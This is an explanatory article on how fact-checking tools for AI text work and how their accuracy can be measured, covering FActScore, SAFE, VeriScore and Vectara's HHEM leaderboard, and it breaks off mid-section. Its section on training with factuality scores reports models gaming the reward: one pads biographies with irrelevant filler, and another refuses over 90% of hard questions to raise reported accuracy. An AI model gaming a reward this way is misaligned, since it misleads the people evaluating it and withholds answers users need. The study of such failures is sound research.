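# Third-party fact-checking tools for AI-generated text, and how the tools themselves can be checked

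## What an external checker does, and why checking it threatens a regress

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write more text. Some of its sentences are false, and these usually read as smoothly as the true ones. A statement that the model's source or the facts do not support is commonly called a hallucination. External fact-checking tools, or checkers, are separate systems that judge whether a model's text is accurate. Companies sell some of them, and researchers and charities have built others.

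For *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), Guan, Dodge and colleagues hired workers to compare model-written paragraphs with Wikipedia. Five of the 22 usable paragraphs by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the best writer of the four models in the study, were factual throughout. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still make mistakes, some of them harder to spot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with research papers by AI agents in which a number appears in the experiment's records but belongs to something other than what the sentence describes. Asking the same model whether it is sure is of limited help, because the second answer draws on the same training as the first, and this is why people are interested in external checkers.

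### Third party to whom?

Sellers of checkers like to call them "third-party" tools, a term with a fairly exact meaning in product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, sorts assessments by who performs them. The provider of a product performs a first-party assessment, and a buyer or user performs a second-party one. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

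A company with no ties to OpenAI that checks text from ChatGPT is a third party with respect to that text. If the same company then publishes an accuracy figure for its own checker, that test is first-party, because the company is assessing its own product. The test is still first-party if the company hires an outside laboratory that acts on its behalf and under its control. Being independent of the model's maker is therefore different from being tested independently of the checker's seller, and a tool can easily meet only one of these conditions.

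Such ties mattered in a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, described in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). Auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. The size of the effect for software can't be estimated from this trial, but the result is a reason to ask who paid for a test. For much the same reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose financial and advisory ties.

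### From a sentence to a score

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps, which an invented example can show. A visitor gives a model a tourist leaflet about a bridge and asks for a summary. The model writes, "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1934 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day."

The checker first extracts claims, which are single statements it can judge true or false. Usually a language model does this, following a prompt. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instructs the model to list every distinct checkable claim, split compound sentences, add nothing new, and err toward too many claims rather than too few. The bridge sentence yields two claims, that the bridge opened in 1934 and that it carries 9,000 vehicles a day. Mistakes can occur even at this step. If the extraction drops the words "a day", the verdict will concern a claim that nobody made, even if every later step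 works perfectly. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes this gap in the checking of research results, where a validated tool can be right about what it ran, but what it ran differs from what the author stated.

The checker next searches for evidence. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) retrieves five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia when it checks biographies, and uses Google Search for a broader set of topics. A language model then receives each claim with its evidence and returns a verdict, "supported" or "not supported". Finally, the checker computes a score, which in the simplest case is the share of claims with a "supported" verdict. Newer designs rearrange these steps. *EAVer* (2026), for instance, groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low, and keeps the evidence to avoid repeating searches.

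The verdict "not supported" can cover both a claim that the evidence contradicts and a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Guan and colleagues counted the two separately. In GPT-3.5's paragraphs, their workers found 37% of sentences factual and 37% false, and found no evidence either way for the remaining 25%. A checker with only two verdicts would have reported that 25% as failures.

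The choice of evidence can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the leaflet gives 1934 as the opening year and 6,000 vehicles a day as the traffic, while the county's records give 1936 and its latest count is 9,000. Against the leaflet, the text's opening year passes and its traffic figure fails. Checking against the county's records gives the opposite result for each claim, but the score is 50% both times.

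Comparing a text with the leaflet measures faithfulness, which is whether the text agrees with a given document, even if that document is false. Comparing it with the records measures factuality, which is whether the text agrees with the facts, judged from evidence beyond any one given document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful summary, which says the regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the news article reports its approval. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, attributes the whole difference to the reference source, and would reserve the word "hallucination" for text that departs from the user's input or the model's training data. Others use the term more loosely, so a "hallucination rate" may measure either property.

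In practice, a factuality check also compares the text with documents, though better ones. If the county clerk wrote down the wrong year, a checker that relies on the clerk's record will make the same mistake.

### Measuring a checker

To measure how good a checker is, a tester needs claims whose correct verdicts are already available. The verdicts the tester takes as correct form the answer key. Here are invented results for 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false according to the answer key.

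| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are false, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half the flags are wrong, even though the checker flags only 10% of true claims, because there are nine times as many true claims as false ones.

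The share of claims that a checker flags follows from the same quantities:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

In the table this is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.17. If the same checker reads text in which only 1% of claims are false, it will flag 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.107, or 10.7% of the claims, and only about one flag in thirteen will be right. The flagged share is not an estimate of how much of the text is false, because this checker would flag 10% of the claims even in perfectly accurate text.

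Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% in the table, but a "checker" that passes everything without reading it would score 90%. In one real test set that Guan and colleagues used, 433 of 613 statements were true, so always answering "true" scored 70.6%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging sensitivity with specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. On this measure, the checker in the table scores 85% and the one that passes everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

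Macro F1 serves a similar purpose. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims given the label that deserved it) and recall (the share of claims deserving the label that got it). For "false", precision is 47% and recall is 80%, so F1 is 0.59. For "true", they are 98% and 90%, so F1 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.76, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. A checker that labeled every claim "true" would score 0.47.

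Even correct published figures need careful reading, because authors differ on what they count as a hit. *Beyond fabrication* reports a recall of 0.95 over 211 labelled claims for a verifier built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, where recall is the share of good claims, those that trace back to the right record, that the verifier accepted. It also accepted 19 of the 53 claims that did not trace back to the right record, so its sensitivity to errors was 34 in 53, or 64%.

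Accuracy figures also transfer poorly from one body of text to another, so a sensitivity of 80% describes a checker only on the text used to test it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 21 general language models as judges, meaning that they were prompted to grade another model's output. Across 541,000 judgements, every model's raw agreement with the expected answers was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its agreement corrected for chance, and some models moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between test sets.

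### The regress

Filling in any cell of the table above requires already knowing which 100 claims are false. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, observes that using models as judges moves the difficulty from evaluating the task to evaluating the evaluator.

1. A reader has good reason to rely on a checker's verdicts only if the reader has good reason to think the checker accurate on text of that kind.
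2. Good reason to think a checker accurate comes from comparing its verdicts with some other judgement of the same claims, such as an answer key.
3. The comparison is worth no more than that other judgement.
4. The other judgement comes from a person, a document or a program that can also be wrong, so the reader needs good reason to rely on it too.
5. Therefore the reader needs a further comparison to vouch for the first, another to vouch for that one, and so on without end.

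Premise 4 is no technicality, since answer keys do contain errors and several checkers can agree on the same mistake.

The argument goes back to the ancient Greek sceptics. Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), set out five "modes" in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that sceptics used to bring an opponent to suspend judgement. Tradition credits these modes to an earlier sceptic called Agrippa. Three of them describe what can happen when someone keeps asking for the proof behind a proof. The chain may go on for ever, so that the argument never gets a starting point. It may turn back on itself, so that two claims each rest on the other. Or it may stop at something the speaker simply assumes, in which case, Sextus objected, an opponent may just as well assume the opposite. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the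 Challenge of Disagreement* points out that the modes depend on each other, because whoever escapes one of these outcomes runs into another.

All three have counterparts in the testing of checkers. A new test set may need another test set to validate it. Experts or an official register may serve as the stopping point. Critics of language-model judges fear the circle most. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when a model judges a model's text, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor better calibration can fix this.

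The charge of circularity seems too strong for checkers that look things up. Of the four models that Guan and colleagues tested, FLAN-T5 generated the least factual text but was the best at checking facts. On one set of claims about Wikipedia topics, it was right 74% of the time from memory and 94% of the time with retrieved passages. The passages added information from outside the model, so the check was not entirely circular. The charge fits a model that checks from memory much better, though it still applies to how a model interprets the passages it retrieves.

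### Detectors and known signals

Physicists have met the same difficulty with instruments. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were picking up gravitational waves, about seven peaks a day. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins used the episode to describe the "experimenters' regress", and Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* reproduces the main passages. A good detector gives the correct output. Whether that output is seven peaks a day or none depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth, and finding that out requires a good detector. Collins concluded that no purely technical criterion could break the circle, and that the scientists broke it by agreeing among themselves.

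The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) and elsewhere. He argued that experimenters can establish that an instrument is trustworthy by testing it on signals they already understand. A new spectrometer, for example, should reproduce the known lines of hydrogen before anyone believes its results for an unfamiliar substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, applies this argument to Weber. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics had also exchanged data and programs, and had run Weber's preferred analysis on their own data without finding an effect. Weber had reported coincidences between two detectors from data taken four hours apart.

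Collins replied, without accusing the critics of irrationality, that one can always dispute whether the substitute signal resembles the real one. An electrostatic pulse at one end of a bar is not obviously equivalent to a wave passing through the whole bar, and Weber could have held out longer by refusing the calibration. In Collins's view, the calibration settled the matter only because people agreed to accept the pulse as a substitute for the wave. Franklin's side has the stronger argument in this case, because the critics had several independent checks that agreed. But Collins's general point still holds, and it applies directly to checkers.

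The known signal for a checker is a planted error, a mistake that the tester puts into a text on purpose. If the tester changes 1936 to 1963 in an accurate account of the bridge, the right verdict on that claim is known in advance. But a checker that catches swapped digits may miss the subtler errors that models make unprompted. Weber's generation had no way to observe gravitational waves besides their detectors, whereas testers can verify many claims without the checker, though this is slow and expensive. For example, someone can stand on a bridge for a day and count vehicles.

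### Estimating an error rate

A route that is too expensive for every claim may be affordable for a few hundred. Premise 1 asks for good reason to think a checker accurate, and there are two ways to read this. One might want assurance that each verdict is right. If a tool has judged a million claims, a second checker must then judge the same million, a third must go over the second's work, and the cost never stops growing. Or one might want to know how often the tool is wrong. For that, a tester can draw 400 of the verdicts at random and have careful people judge the same claims. If they disagree with the tool on 40, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about three points either way. That margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on whether the tool judged ten thousand claims or a million. (Sensitivity is harder to pin down: if only 40 of the 400 claims are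 false, the margin around a sensitivity of 80% is about twelve points.)

The careful people also make mistakes, but these have a limited effect on the estimate. With two possible verdicts, each human mistake can change the count of the tool's errors by at most one. If the people are wrong on no more than 2% of the sample, the tool's error rate on that sample lies between 8% and 12%, however the two sets of mistakes overlap. Specialists could test the 2% figure by re-examining 150 of the human verdicts at random. Finding no mistakes would support it at the usual 95% level. Each further round of checking addresses a smaller uncertainty, and the tester can stop when what remains is too small to affect the decision. Estimation may therefore end the regress after a finite amount of work, but it doesn't show whether any single verdict is correct, so it offers little comfort to a reader who cares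 about one particular claim.

Philosophers have argued over whether a chain of this sort must end in something certain. C. I. Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, and Hans Reichenbach called that a fallacy. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, side with Reichenbach and give the mathematics. In one of their examples, each statement in a chain has a probability of 0.99 if the next one is true and 0.04 if it is false. With one statement between the conclusion and the starting point, raising the starting point's probability from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the conclusion's from 0.71 to about 0.94. With a hundred in between, the conclusion's probability is 0.80 in both cases. Each link passes on only 0.99 − 0.04, or 95%, of any difference in probability, so the starting point has less influence as the chain gets longer.

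The result helps a tester less than it seems to, because it assumes that the strength of every link is known, and with checkers that strength is in doubt. The 2% in the example above is an estimate of one link's strength, and it is only as reliable as the specialists behind it. Suppose the county's records have the wrong year for the bridge. The tool, the careful people and the specialists all consult those records and agree, so the measured error rate is low. A larger sample would not reveal the mistake. A newspaper from the day the bridge opened might, if one survives and someone thinks to look for it.

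## FActScore and its successors: checking a long text claim by claim

Most checkers for long answers follow a method first used on biographies. A model's biography of someone usually mixes true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole text is of little use. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to check, since *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. The method therefore splits each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of them on average.

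FActScore is the share of these facts that a chosen source supports. For a text y and a source C,

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out of the average. The formula mentions a source and not the truth, and this was deliberate, because Min and colleagues wanted users to pick a source they trust. They themselves picked Wikipedia. They also assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well. Many other kinds of writing don't.

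### The human study and the automatic estimator

For their human study, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the very obscure, and asked three systems of the time for a biography of each. Freelance fact-checkers checked the biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

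The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either. Two people judged the same text for a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Min and colleagues attributed 21% of the disagreements they examined to plain mistakes. Most of the others were debatable. For instance, people could disagree about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, because the title of his Wikipedia page includes the word "inventor", but someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented one.

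Human checking cost $4 per biography, so FActScore also includes an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a search of the subject's Wikipedia page retrieves five passages, and a language model uses them to label each fact true or false. One version uses ChatGPT for the labels. Another uses a small LLaMA model and a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is. This version counts a fact as true only if it passes both tests.

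| | InstructGPT's text | ChatGPT's text | PerplexityAI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from people | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score from the LLaMA estimator | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Score from the ChatGPT estimator | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| F1 on unsupported facts, LLaMA estimator | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| F1 on unsupported facts, ChatGPT estimator | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, where error is the gap between the estimated score and the human one. Picking the best estimator for each of the three systems achieves this, but no single estimator did so for all three.

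On ChatGPT's text, the LLaMA estimator missed the human score by only 0.4 points and the ChatGPT estimator missed it by 6.8, even though the ChatGPT estimator was clearly better at judging individual facts. Most of the ChatGPT estimator's mistakes were in the same direction, passing facts that Wikipedia did not support, so they added up. The LLaMA estimator made more mistakes, but they went both ways and largely cancelled out.

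An invented case makes the arithmetic plain. A text contains 1,000 claims, 400 of them false. A checker passes 100 of the false claims and fails 100 of the true ones. It reports 600 supported claims, which is exactly the right number, and 200 of its verdicts are wrong. An editor who deleted everything the checker flagged would remove 100 true statements and leave 100 false ones in place. In general,

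error in the score = (1 − sensitivity) × base rate − false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

and for a given checker the two terms cancel at only one base rate. The checker in this example has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of about 17%. If it keeps those rates on a text in which only 10% of claims are false, it will report a score of 77.5% when the right figure is 90%. This may be part of the reason why the LLaMA estimator did well on the two less accurate systems and came out ten points too low on PerplexityAI. *EAVer* reports a separate "false support rate", and a figure for errors in one direction can't benefit from this kind of cancelling.

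The score also depends on which models do the checking. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with open models and rescored ten systems. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 59.9% and 73.1% under the original method's two settings. The ranking of the ten systems hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.99. FActScore is therefore much better suited to choosing between two models than to judging how much of a text to believe.

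### Searching the web instead

FActScore checks a biography against its subject's Wikipedia page, which leaves out a great deal. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but it appears only on the film's page. Splitting a text into claims can also cause problems, since no checker can verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without the film's title.

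SAFE (2024) checks facts using Google Search. According to Zhao and colleagues, it rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, drops facts it classifies as irrelevant, and by default runs five searches for each remaining fact before giving a verdict. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need the rewriting step, and it uses each claim as a search query. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

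Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with their simpler design, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if Wikipedia does not support the fact. Three annotators with free use of the internet judged 786 facts from biographies, and the majority verdict served as the answer key.

| | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
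| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Zhao and colleagues think SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and noise, and that search snippets often lack the context a Wikipedia article supplies. However, they were testing their own tool, BAFE. They also measured agreement as plain accuracy, the share of facts on which a checker and the annotators gave the same verdict. Elsewhere in the paper, BAFE finds 90% to 95% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies supported. If the 786 facts came from similar text, a checker that marked every fact as supported would have agreed with the annotators about as often as BAFE did.

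The checkers look much less reliable when measured by balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on three test sets, the largest with 5,020 sentences from model responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE averaged 53.5% and VeriScore 64.5%. The paper's own checker, also called ElementCheck, averaged 64.8%, only 0.3 percentage points above VeriScore. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but VeriScore did no better with GPT-5.1 (63.7%). The scoring was somewhat harsh on SAFE and VeriScore, which judge individual claims, because it failed a whole sentence if any claim in it failed.

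An experiment in the same paper varied the amount of evidence. With ten search snippets per sentence, a stripped-down version of ElementCheck had a plain accuracy of 79% but caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. It caught 11% with twenty snippets and 9% with longer extracts from full web pages. The extra evidence seems to have given the model more material in which to find apparent support. Adding a second search, aimed at whatever the first had left unsettled, raised the share caught with ten snippets to 52%.

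### True claims that make a bad answer

A tool that checks claims one at a time can miss that they don't fit together. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote in a biography of Dick Hanley that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the year of death is that of a different Dick Hanley, from American football. Wikipedia supports each statement separately, so the text gets a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two people into one.

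Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 such ambiguous names and proposed a stricter score. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks them all against a single matching Wikipedia page. Annotators applied both scores to 300 paragraphs. Under the stricter score, Llama-2-13b-chat fell from 94.8% to 78.4% and another model, Tulu, fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, which put Tulu ahead. Chiang and Lee chose the names for their ambiguity, so mix-ups are presumably rarer in ordinary use. The stricter score also adds a check only for mistaken identity. As they point out, it would pass a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, since each half is true.

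Omissions are harder still, because a share of supported claims contains no information about claims the text never made. Writing less, and only what is certain, is an easy way to raise it. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England with a high score that never explains how she got back into the line of succession. VeriScore tries to deal with this by adding a measure of recall,

recall = the smaller of 1 and S ÷ K

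where S is the number of supported claims and K the number of correct claims one would expect in a good answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of supported claims. Testers commonly set K to the median number of claims in answers from a pool of models, so a model's score depends on the company it keeps. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rescored one model's biographies with a K of 5 and then of 29, the score dropped from 0.44 to 0.33 without a word of the text changing. Recall of this kind also measures quantity only. Twenty trivial facts count for as much as the twenty that matter.

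The alternative is to list what a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts such a list from retrieved documents and uses a language model to rate each fact's importance. With all facts weighted equally, GPT-4o-mini covered 43% of the listed facts on one set of general questions and 9% on biographies. According to the abstract, models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but three of the six models did better on recall on the general questions.

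*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by specifying the order of steps, the minimum number of examples from an open-ended set, and which facts are essential. A contradiction lowers the score more than an omission. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7% on the paper's 1,813 questions. Lists like these fill a gap, but each one is another answer key. In Jafari and colleagues' method, a language model writes the key from search results. Chen and colleagues had a model draft it and people verify it, which is slower but easier to trust.

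### The same claims, different evidence

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the clearest test of how much the evidence source matters. They used biographies written by six versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with no extra training for factuality and five trained by different methods. VeriScore first checked every claim against ten web search results. The researchers then kept the same claims and verifying model but replaced the web results with passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

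Precision (the share of claims with a "supported" verdict) fell by about twenty points for every version that wrote at length when the checker used Wikipedia instead of the web. The untrained model had started at only 35%. Wikipedia supported just two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. The ranking also changed, so someone choosing a training method would have reached a different conclusion. Two of the trained versions, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, FactGRPO by a statistically significant margin.

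One explanation is that many of the claims were true but too minor for Wikipedia. Min and colleagues tested this in 2023 by searching the web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. Amatya and colleagues' figures imply a larger share, roughly a quarter. The web may contain more support than Min and colleagues found, or a checker given ten snippets may mark claims as supported too readily.

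In a human audit, two authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. VeriScore matched their joint verdict 84% of the time. This figure may overstate its accuracy, because it covers only claims on which the two agreed, and they agreed on just 78%. Judged against the search results, 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts on the agreed claims were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Its errors were therefore mainly rejections of claims that the search results did support. The web-based precision is probably too low, and the Wikipedia-based figure lower still.

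Even the list of claims varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted the same list both times for fewer than half of them.

### When the score becomes a training reward

An automatic score can be used to train a model as well as to grade a finished one. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Other methods score a batch of answers beforehand and train the model to prefer the better ones. Either way, the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly passes, so the checker's mistakes are no longer random noise. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure.

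FactGRPO is a good example, since its reward comes directly from VeriScore. With S supported claims out of T, it is

reward = S ÷ (1 + T) + a bonus for detail + a bonus for relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the method's original paper, reported a rise in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%. It sensibly used a weaker model for the verdicts during training and GPT-4o for the final evaluation, but both stages used VeriScore's method. Both would therefore miss anything VeriScore overlooks by design.

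In the developers' released configuration, the bonus for detail is zero and the bonus for relevance is at most 0.1, so a true but irrelevant claim earns nearly the same reward as a relevant one. Amatya and colleagues found that irrelevant claims could score highly in their first run, which left out the relevance bonus. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93 out of 1. When they asked about the humorist Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

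They found such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describe this as reward hacking. But that was the lowest share among the versions that wrote at length, which ranged up to 46%. Although there is strong evidence that filler earns reward, the evidence that FactGRPO learned to write more of it is weak.

KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives a short answer 2 points if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and gives 1 point for declining to answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, attempting an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which beats declining only when p is above two-thirds. The model therefore scores best by refusing hard questions, and in four of Amatya and colleagues' runs it ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. A fifth run, which followed the paper's settings in full, avoided this. But the version that KnowRL's developers released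 declined 93% of 500 hard questions, up from 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, yet its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves out refusals.

The fifth method, FAITH, ended with biographies about three words long. The results for all the methods are below. VeriScore scored the biographies using web evidence, and GPT-4o graded the answers to a separate set of short questions, TruthfulQA.

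| | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision but is plainly the least useful. None of the methods substantially improved factuality on any of the study's four question sets. Once irrelevant claims were filtered out, FactGRPO gained a statistically significant 0.017 on the combined score for biographies, but the gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed K from 20 to 23.

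They also tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setting, and none fully replicated. FLAME again improved factuality, but they could not reproduce the finding that it does so without reducing helpfulness. FactAlign's released model outperformed its starting model, but a retrained version did worse than the model it started from.

In this study, the choice of evidence, K and grading model each changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. A published gain of a few points from one such pipeline is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more truthful. The results don't rule out training on such scores, because the figures in the table come from one small model and a single training run per method, and FactGRPO got only about a tenth of its original training. Larger models with full training might do better.

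### When the evidence comes from a model too

Looking things up makes checking less circular only if the evidence comes from outside the model, such as an encyclopaedia article from 2018 rather than a web page that the same model wrote last month.

Suppose a travel site publishes a model-written page that says the Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1934, when it opened in 1936. A second model with much the same training makes the same mistake in a visitor's summary. The checker searches the web, finds the travel site, and returns "supported", although it has only compared one model's output with another's. If nine more sites have copied the page, ten results will agree and the checker's verdict will look even better supported. Someone could also do this on purpose, by publishing a false claim on several pages that a search engine ranks highly.

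Models sometimes repeat errors from their sources. One of PerplexityAI's biographies falsely stated that the film *Kick* had won its producer several awards. Min and colleagues traced the error to Wikipedia, where a table correctly listed one award but a sentence in the text said there were several, citing a news article that did not support it. A checker that retrieved only that sentence would have accepted the biography's false statement.

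The agreement figures for VeriScore and SAFE don't measure how common such cases are. Amatya and colleagues' annotators had to judge each claim only by the evidence on the screen, not by their own knowledge. The 97% figure therefore means that the retrieved pages supported the claims VeriScore accepted. Accepting a claim counted as correct even if the page supporting it was false. Zhao and colleagues' annotators could search freely, so they had a better chance of noticing a false page, but they were searching the same web as SAFE and could have relied on the same false pages.

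A dated copy of Wikipedia offers some protection because nobody can add pages to it afterwards, but it lacks the evidence the web has for many claims and contains nothing about later events. Relying on web search is riskier when the checker supplies a training reward. A model rewarded for claims with web support will also be rewarded for popular falsehoods, and some of what it writes will end up on the web, where the next checker will search.

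## Vectara's hallucination detector, and vendors who test their own tools

When a language model summarises a document, a checker can skip the web search, because the document itself is the evidence. The checker only has to judge whether the summary is faithful to the document, which a fairly small program can do. One of the most popular of these programs is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Its maker, Vectara, sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents. Vectara also uses HHEM to publish a ranking of other companies' language models.

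### How HHEM scores a summary

HHEM is a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories without generating text. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the original version as a cross-encoder built on a small Microsoft language model. A cross-encoder reads the source and the summary together as one input, so it can relate the words in one to the words in the other, and outputs a single probability. HHEM's developers trained it first on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and then on collections of summaries.

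A score near 1 means the source supports the summary, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The Tarnwick Bridge leaflet gives a figure of 6,000 vehicles a day, so a summary that gives 9,000 should score close to 0. The score covers the whole summary, so it doesn't show which claim is unsupported, and one small error can produce the same verdict as ten serious ones.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues that a small classifier is faster and cheaper than a language-model judge and avoids the "echo chamber" of models grading models. The last point has some merit, because a classifier learns from labelled examples and not just from general text. But readers have to trust those labels, and Vectara keeps most training details confidential.

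### The leaderboard

Vectara gives every model the same articles and asks for a short summary of each, using only information in the article. Its detector, HHEM, scores the summaries, and the share it flags is the model's "hallucination rate". Refusals don't count towards this rate, but Vectara publishes an "answer rate" beside it, so readers can notice if a model declines the difficult articles.

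In November 2023, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0% on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. By August 2025, a rate of 0.9% ranked fifth, and the leaderboard could no longer separate the best models, so Vectara replaced it with a harder version in late 2025. The new version uses over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. The collection includes legal, medical and financial texts and technical manuals, with articles of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The articles are not public, and the detector is now HHEM-2.3, a paid product.

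At the launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and much stronger at reasoning, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since overtaken most of these. Vectara attributes the jump from the old rates to the harder articles, but the detector had also changed. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the paid version, HHEM-2.3, with the free one, HHEM-2.1-Open, on summaries from RAGTruth, a public test set. The paid version caught at least 76% of the hallucinated summaries at every document length, and the free one never caught more than 38%. A detector that catches twice as many hallucinations will report higher rates even if the models and articles stay the same.

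### FaithBench, a test made of hard cases

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the free version of HHEM. Nine of its ten authors worked at Vectara when they did the research, so this too is a first-party test, though the results are unflattering.

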